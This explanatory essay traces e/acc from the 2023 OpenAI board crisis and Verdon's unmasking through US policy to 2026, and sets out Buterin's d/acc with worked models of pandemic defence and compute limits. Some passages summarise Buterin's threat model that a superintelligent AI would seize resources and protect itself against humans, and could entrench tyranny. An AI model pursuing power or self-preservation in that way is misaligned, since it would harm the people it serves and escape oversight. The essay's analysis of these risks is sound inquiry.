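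They testified in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its non-profit purpose. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors, at their request, a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. His doubts therefore dated back to at least 2022, when e/acc was a few people talking late at night on Twitter.

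At the trial in May 2026, the jury watched video testimony in which Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Altman replied that he did not recognise himself in this description (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did not rule on the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman.

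Directors who are supposed to oversee a dangerous technology depend on what the chief executive tells them, so candour and safety are hard to separate here. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). McCauley said the directors doubted that they had meaningful oversight of the business at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he included safe AGI among such goals, according to a court report on the website of the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

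Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. Her answer was unusual for a company director and fits the idea that some of the board put safety before the business, so the popular story contains some truth about effective altruism's role. There is very little evidence for the role it gives e/acc. Altman's return owed a great deal to Microsoft and to employees who were ready to leave, while e/acc supporters are known only to have commented on it.

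### Forbes names Beff Jezos

On 1 December, Forbes published an article by Emily Baker-White identifying Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer. Baker-White first matched details that Jezos had let slip about himself with public facts about Verdon. Forbes then had Catalin Grigoras, director of the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, compare recordings of Jezos with talks Verdon had given under his own name. Grigoras found that the speaker in one Jezos recording was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than to be anyone else.

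That is how Forbes put it, but the number is probably a likelihood ratio, the usual result of a forensic voice comparison, which means something slightly different:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{the recordings sound this alike} \mid \text{same speaker})}{P(\text{the recordings sound this alike} \mid \text{different speakers})}$$

The ratio measures how strongly the recordings favour one explanation over the other. The odds that the speaker was Verdon are that ratio multiplied by the odds before the recordings were compared. If Jezos was equally likely to be any of 8 billion people, a ratio of about 3 million would still leave odds of roughly 2,700 to 1 against Verdon. If the biographical details had already narrowed the field to a thousand people, the odds would be almost 3,000 to 1 in his favour. The identification therefore depended as much on the biographical matching as on the ratio. Verdon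 settled the question by confirming to Forbes that the account was his.

Verdon was a 31-year-old French-Canadian physicist with a doctorate in applied mathematics and quantum information. He had spent three years at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and left to found Extropic in 2022, the year he started e/acc. Extropic was designing hardware to run AI models. He said the hardware would harness thermodynamics, the science he had also used to justify e/acc. Forbes reported that some of his starting capital came from an NFT (digital collectible) business that had begun as an April Fools' joke. Shortly after the article appeared, he announced that Extropic had raised $14.1 million in seed funding.

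In the interview Verdon defined e/acc's goal as the growth of civilisation, measured by how much energy it produces and consumes. He said that anyone who creates an ideology in the age of social media has to "engineer it to be viral". He also thought technology could eventually solve legal and social problems, since law was "just natural language code". Fred Turner, a Stanford professor of communications who has studied accelerationism, told Forbes that the world doesn't work like that, but that anyone who can persuade people it does gains "a lot of the power that normally accrues to governments".

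### Was it doxxing?

Forbes said it named Verdon because it believed this was in the public interest "as Jezos's influence grows". He had only about 50,000 followers on X, but Andreessen had called him a patron saint, Garry Tan called him "brother" and Musk had praised his memes. E/acc's supporters called the article doxxing, the publication of a private person's identity against their will. Forbes had already rejected the word, arguing that doxxing means revealing private information, such as a home address, with malicious intent, and that naming the person behind a prominent account is different. Fortune (2023) used both terms, writing that Forbes had published an article "identifying (or 'doxing')" him.

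The complaint has some force. Many of e/acc's early members used pseudonyms because they feared trouble at work, and people can judge an argument about thermodynamics or regulation without knowing who made it. If popularity alone justified exposure, no successful writer could stay anonymous. But Forbes had a better reason to name Jezos than his influence. He was campaigning against limits on AI while running an AI company, Extropic, in which Tan had invested, and his readers could not see that he stood to gain. He had once joked on Twitter about Extropic, "If you knew what I was building, you'd try to ban it." That joke, together with his arguments against bans, gave the public a fair reason to ask who he was.

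The exposure did Verdon little visible harm, and his name quickly became an asset. The day after the article, he posted a photograph of himself under his real name, and The New Atlantis reproduced it. On 8 December he gave his side of the story on the Upstream podcast, in the episode *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). The other guests included bayeslord, who remained anonymous. This outcome isn't much of a defence of Forbes's decision to name Verdon, because Forbes could not have known how things would turn out.

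Roose profiled e/acc in the New York Times on 10 December. Verdon declined to speak to him. Roose had first heard of e/acc about a year before and dismissed it as "a fringe novelty", until Andreessen and other well-known figures began to turn up. He found that the unmasking had removed some of the movement's mystique but had not reduced its followers' enthusiasm. By the end of the year e/acc, which had been mostly pseudonymous accounts in January, had a public leader. On 29 December the podcaster Lex Fridman released an interview with Verdon and introduced him as the creator of e/acc.

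### Washington's answer

The federal government had moved toward more oversight of AI. In July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration secured voluntary commitments from seven leading developers to let experts inspect their products before release. At the end of October, a week before the nightclub party, Biden issued an executive order that required any company building a model above a set amount of computing power to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. The Economist thought these reporting rules might in time extend to open-source models, which "Keep AI Open" was meant to prevent.

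In early December Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, mentioned the movement at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual conference on military policy. "Effective acceleration," she said, "we can't embrace that with AI. It's too dangerous." She added that "you can't break things" with AI, an allusion to Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things". Roose wrote that e/acc's followers took such warnings as proof that they had "trolled the right people".

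Raimondo's remark shows that a cabinet secretary had heard the name, or something close to it, but not that e/acc had changed a policy. The administration had already chosen regulation, and she brought the movement up in order to reject it. The Free Press, which was friendlier to e/acc, also thought effective altruists dominated policy discussions in Washington. E/acc's supporters could point mostly to conversation, parties and hackathons. Chris Prucha of Notion called GrowSF, a non-profit campaigning for more housing, better schools and a well-funded police force in San Francisco, "the first physical manifestation" of e/acc. But people wanted those things long before e/acc emerged in 2022, and can want them without accepting its theory of entropy.

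### From 2024 to 2026

Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024 revived the label. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism when commenting on the result, and other technology executives welcomed the prospect of less regulation. That December, in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), an interview about whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", Verdon still argued that AGI should arrive quickly and that no single company or government should control it.

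Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. E/acc's followers had wanted changes of this kind, but so had investors with far more money and better access. Andreessen's firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to back candidates who favoured lighter rules. Andreessen was both e/acc's most famous convert and an investor who lobbied, and he would have had reasons to oppose regulation even if Verdon had never posted anything. Some official language resembles e/acc's. On 16 September 2026 an X account linked to the Department of War posted that "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country", as Mathur (2026) reported in *P(doom)*. E/acc had been mocking effective altruism for four years, but that is not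 evidence that it influenced the post. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, argues that the belief in a moral duty to build AGI as fast as possible has spread well beyond the fringes of the industry, but people can hold that belief without having heard of e/acc.

Inside the AI companies, opinion moved the other way. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Musk and Altman had backed Amodei's call. The Free Press had once described Altman as e/acc's "poster boy".

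## Vitalik Buterin's d/acc: speeding up defence instead of everything

Six days after OpenAI's board agreed to take Altman back, Vitalik Buterin (2023) published *My techno-optimism*, which offered an alternative to e/acc that kept much of its enthusiasm. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record that thousands of computers keep jointly so that no single company controls it. He was answering Andreessen's Manifesto of the month before, and he took comments from both sides of the argument, including from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm. He called his position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

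Buterin agreed with e/acc that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does great harm. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the world wars and the Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. He thought American drug regulators were much too slow to approve treatments, and cited the delays to Covid tests and to vaccines for Covid and malaria. He complained that bioethicists treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. Andreessen had made the same point about delay and called it murder. Buterin did not call it that, and he also considered the deaths that speed might cause.

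### Direction as well as speed

Buterin's first disagreement with e/acc was about direction. He argued that some technologies do good much more reliably than others, and that pursuing profit won't automatically lead to them. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. He credited both successes to deliberate action rather than Andreessen's "techno-capital machine". Ozone is the better example, since manufacturers had little reason of their own to give up chemicals that sold well. With solar power, competition between manufacturers did a lot to lower prices once public money had created a market.

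He also saw AI as a new type of mind that might overtake ours, rather than one more tool like the printing press or the aeroplane. Pessimists had been wrong about those inventions, he conceded, but he thought AI was better compared to much rarer events, such as humans surpassing monkeys or the origin of life. He argued that a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) would find it useful to acquire resources and protect itself, whatever its goal, in almost every case. Humans hold those resources and could threaten the system's safety.

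*My techno-optimism* cites a 2022 survey as showing that machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5 to 10 per cent on average. That overstates the result a little, because the survey's questions also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, repeated it in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and the median answers were again 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. The surveys show that the worry is common among people who build AI, but they are weak evidence about the risk itself, because nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions.

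Buterin thought that even an AI that obeyed its owners could do permanent harm by making a tyranny impossible to remove. He quoted a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Old empires could not watch everyone, and rulers had to rely on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. AI could remove both limits by monitoring everyone and replacing soldiers with robots. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that the same methods would let 500 people, or even five, control a whole country. Opponents of such a regime would have nowhere to regroup. This danger does not depend on machines having goals, so people who find the extinction argument far-fetched still have to address it.

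### Who would hold the power

Buterin thought plans from both camps relied too much on a few people using great power well. Some people in AI safety wanted a single multinational consortium to build AGI, and he expected such a consortium to grow into a minimal world government. E/acc's supporters were enthusiastic about military technology, and he asked whether that meant betting everything on the American government staying good.

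Buterin cited OpenAI's board as a recent example of a failed safeguard. He called the company's structure well intentioned but "an abject failure" in practice, because a handful of directors had made a huge decision based on secret information and refused to explain it. Later evidence that they fired Sam Altman over concerns about his candour doesn't weaken this complaint, which was about how they made the decision. But openness might not have made the board an effective safeguard, because an accountable board would have faced the same pressure from Microsoft and the staff.

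Buterin had some evidence that the public shares his distrust of concentrated power. That month he ran polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised by one group with a ten-year lead. He varied the monopolist between a company, a government and a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The samples were small, and people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are probably more suspicious of central authority than most. Respondents also had only two options, so the polls don't show how many would have preferred to let everyone build freely. The results still suggest that licensing schemes, which restrict AI to a few approved developers, may be unpopular. Buterin wondered whether a ban on the most advanced research, with open-source rules for everything else, might be more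 popular.

### Attack, defence and free government

D/acc distinguishes technologies that favour attack, by making it easier to harm people or force things on them, from those that favour defence, by making it easier to resist. Buterin wanted to speed up the defensive ones, especially those people can use without depending on a central protector. This would reduce death and destruction, but he was just as interested in the political effect. His example was Switzerland, which gives much of its power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum. He attributed its survival partly to clever politics and partly to mountains that make it hard to invade. He said the opposite happened on the open Eurasian steppe.

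Geography is a shaky basis for the argument, because mountains also protect local strongmen from anyone who might remove them. Buterin partly acknowledged this when he noted that a faraway emperor leaves room for local rulers to steal and oppress. His better argument is that groups are bad at deciding together whom to punish, so they tend to leave it to a central authority. He had seen this difficulty at Gitcoin Grants, which lets a crowd direct money to projects. Many people hated his proposal to let them also pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful. If people can protect themselves, fewer of these decisions arise. Secure computers reduce the need to invade everyone's privacy in search of hackers, and fast vaccines reduce the need to pursue people who spread a disease.

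*My techno-optimism* divides defence into four domains. Physical defence includes weapons that shoot down missiles, but Buterin thought sturdy infrastructure, such as the Starlink satellites that kept Ukraine online, was more underrated. Biological defence protects people from pandemics, for example by filtering indoor air. For cyber defence he favoured zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a fact without revealing anything else. Someone could use a digital passport to prove that they are a unique citizen of a country without showing which citizen. Information defence deals with falsehood and manipulation, where reasonable people may disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin admired X's Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts. Its algorithm favours notes that people across the political spectrum approve over those with the most votes.

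Blockchains and cryptography, Buterin's own field, get a domain largely to themselves in this list. Most of the biological programme has nothing to do with Ethereum, though, and he had put money into that area, which weakens any suspicion that he built the philosophy around Ethereum. After a windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021, he backed Balvi, a fund that pays for air-quality testing, vaccines and research on germ-killing ultraviolet light, and requires its projects to be open source.

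The principle of promoting technologies that protect and discouraging those that threaten was older than d/acc. Effective altruists called it differential technology development, and a group of Oxford researchers set it out in 2022. Buterin told effective altruists that d/acc was a re-branding of their idea with more stress on democracy, and told e/acc's supporters that it was "a subspecies of e/acc". Both descriptions are fair if one considers only the promotion of protective technologies. An accelerationist can happily build air filters, but e/acc existed to oppose discouraging technologies.

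Sorting technologies into the two kinds is also difficult. Buterin pointed out that nuclear weapons favour attack while nuclear power is roughly neutral, and accepted that some cases would stay ambiguous. Software that finds security flaws is one such case, because its effect depends on whether defenders can patch the flaws before attackers exploit them.

### Clean air against a pandemic

An air filter is a much easier case, because it is nearly useless as a weapon and works whether or not anyone knows where a virus came from. In the follow-up essay *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagined a pandemic in 2042 that dies out. Filters and ventilation have already cut transmission heavily. People carry pocket air testers, put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Only about 60 per cent of people take these precautions, but that is enough to stop the outbreak.

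A simple model shows how this could work. Epidemiologists write $R$ for the number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows if $R$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. If the two measures act independently,

$$R = R_0 \times (1 - a e) \times (1 - c p)$$

Here $R_0$ is the value with no precautions, $a$ is the share of infections spread through shared indoor air, and $e$ is the fraction of those that cleaner air prevents. A share $c$ of people follow the mask-and-stay-home routine, which cuts the infections they pass on by a fraction $p$.

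Suppose that $R_0$ is 3 and that 80 per cent of infections happen through indoor air. Doubling the supply of clean air to a room roughly halves the virus that people in it breathe, so take $e$ as 0.5. Filtering alone brings $R$ down to 1.8. If 60 per cent of people follow the routine and it cuts their onward infections by three-quarters, the routine alone brings $R$ down to 1.65. The outbreak still grows with either measure alone, but the two together bring $R$ down to 0.99, and it stops growing. In the tenth round of infection, one original case would lead to about 59,000 new cases with no precautions, about 360 with filters alone and fewer than one with both measures.

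With $R$ at 0.99, the disease would linger for a long time. For it to end in two months, as Buterin's imaginary pandemic does, the air would have to be much cleaner. If filters prevented 80 per cent of infections through indoor air, $R$ would fall to about 0.6 and each round of infections would be 40 per cent smaller than the last. The scenario is therefore possible only if most buildings already have good filters. Somebody has to pay for them, and much of the benefit goes to people who never enter the building. Buterin accepted that defences like these often lack a business model, and spent part of the 2025 essay on new ways for crowds to fund them.

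A deliberate attacker is harder to stop than a natural virus because the attacker can see which defences exist and choose a disease that spreads by touch or through food. Filters would still block the fastest route, but no single defence can stop every attack.

### Merging with the machines

Buterin recognised that none of this deals with superintelligent AI. He had already rejected a global monopoly. The usual alternative was for many companies to build many AIs so that none could dominate, but he doubted that such a balance would last. Ethereum had tried something similar by encouraging users to run several different programs to maintain the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to under 45, but only because people worked to reduce it. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead before anyone could respond. Even if the balance held, he thought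 humans would end up as the machines' pets.

He preferred to start with AI tools that people steer at every step, such as a drawing program in which artist and machine revise a picture together. Brain-computer interfaces would come next and cut the delay between a thought and the machine's response from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually people might improve their own brains or upload their minds to computers. Frequent human feedback would keep the machine from doing high-level planning alone, and he thought this might also make alignment easier.

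This outcome is surprisingly close to the post-humanism of e/acc's founders, except that Buterin wanted people alive today to undergo the change themselves and keep control throughout. But his plan is vulnerable to his own argument against human masters. He argued that a person giving orders to a superintelligent machine would slow it down, so societies where humans step back would win any competition. A human mind wired into the machine could also slow it down, and competitors would have the same reason to leave it out. Connecting minds to machines helps only if people remain useful to the combined system, or if everyone agrees to keep them in it.

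### The objection from time

Buterin's optimism about technology relied on a pattern in which one generation's inventions cause problems that the next generation's inventions fix. That worked for smog and the ozone layer because people were still alive to fix them. It can't work if the first failure is fatal, and Buterin himself wrote that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. D/acc partly addresses this by calling for defences to be built before an attack, but they have to be ready in time.

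People in AI safety objected that defences might not be ready in time, and Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his essay. Half a century would be long enough to harden the world's computers, buildings and institutions, but six years would not be, if AGI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years later. On that schedule, someone has to slow dangerous technology as well as speed up protective technology. Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered only "vague appeals" on slowing dangerous technology, and in January 2025 he said what he would support if powerful AI might be five years away.

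He began with legal liability, so that people would have to pay for the damage AI does. He wanted it to fall first on users, because they decide what a system does, and then on the companies that offer or develop the system, because many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggested making owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a disaster. Every hospital, laboratory and data centre would then have a reason to improve its security, which is one of the aims of d/acc. Liability also avoids a weakness he saw in SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Such thresholds go out of date quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, for example, had just trained a leading model for about $6 million.

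But liability adds no direct deterrent against a disaster that would leave no courts to enforce it. It could still make companies careful about small disasters and so, indirectly, about large ones. Buterin acknowledged that it would not bind armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of a catastrophe.

If Buterin became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, which would run only if it received three signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every device or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army. The scheme would not affect consumer laptops. If the world's computing power for AI doubled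 every year, a 90 per cent cut would return it to its level a little over three years earlier, and a 99 per cent cut to its level more than six years earlier.

The proposal is striking from someone who had objected to small groups with extreme power, because any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by withholding a signature. The all-or-nothing design partly answers this worry by preventing favouritism, but a captured or incompetent body could still do great damage. The chips would also take years to spread, because existing hardware lacks them. Both measures were meant to gain time for the defences. Buterin described them as stopgaps, since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

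This revision moved d/acc some way from e/acc. The e/acc movement had formed its public identity by opposing a six-month pause, so it could hardly support a mechanism for imposing a two-year one.

### D/acc and e/acc by 2026

Buterin and Verdon debated for more than an hour and a half on 25 March 2026, on a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. The notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) summarise e/acc as "go faster, progress is the only path forward", and d/acc as accelerating carefully or risking a loss of control. They discussed thermodynamics and entropy before reaching their core disagreement, which suggests that Verdon's case still started from physics. The hosts asked whether anyone can steer acceleration, which d/acc assumes is possible. The setting was friendlier to e/acc than to a pause. Eddy Lazzarin, one of the two hosts, also recorded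 "The Case Against an AI Pause", an episode that appears beside the debate on the page for a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

D/acc has produced some institutions, most of them small. Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor, opened a programme called "def/acc". According to an interview with Buterin by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, participants received 12 weeks of living expenses while they looked for co-founders and ideas, and the investor got an option to invest $250,000 in each company. In November 2024 Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, held a one-day d/acc summit. Buterin joined the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado on Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024). His list of the first year's progress included open-source vaccines, Community Notes and government identity documents that use zero-knowledge proofs. People had been working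 on all of these before he coined the name, so their progress doesn't show that d/acc sped them up.

His views kept changing. By May 2026 he was talking about "sanctuary technology", systems that offer safety without taking away individual freedom (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*). In November he backed slowing the race to build AI data centres, according to *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026), although three years earlier he had written that arguments for slowing technology made him "very uneasy".

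Buterin still did not trust the laboratories that promised to be careful. The blogger Scott Alexander had discussed a "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies would gain a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported on 1 December that Buterin thought this could create mistrust even among the companies that cared about safety. He wanted stronger defences in more hands, wider access to models that anyone can download, and cryptographic checks on the most powerful systems. He also called for international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Wider access conflicts with a slowdown, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.
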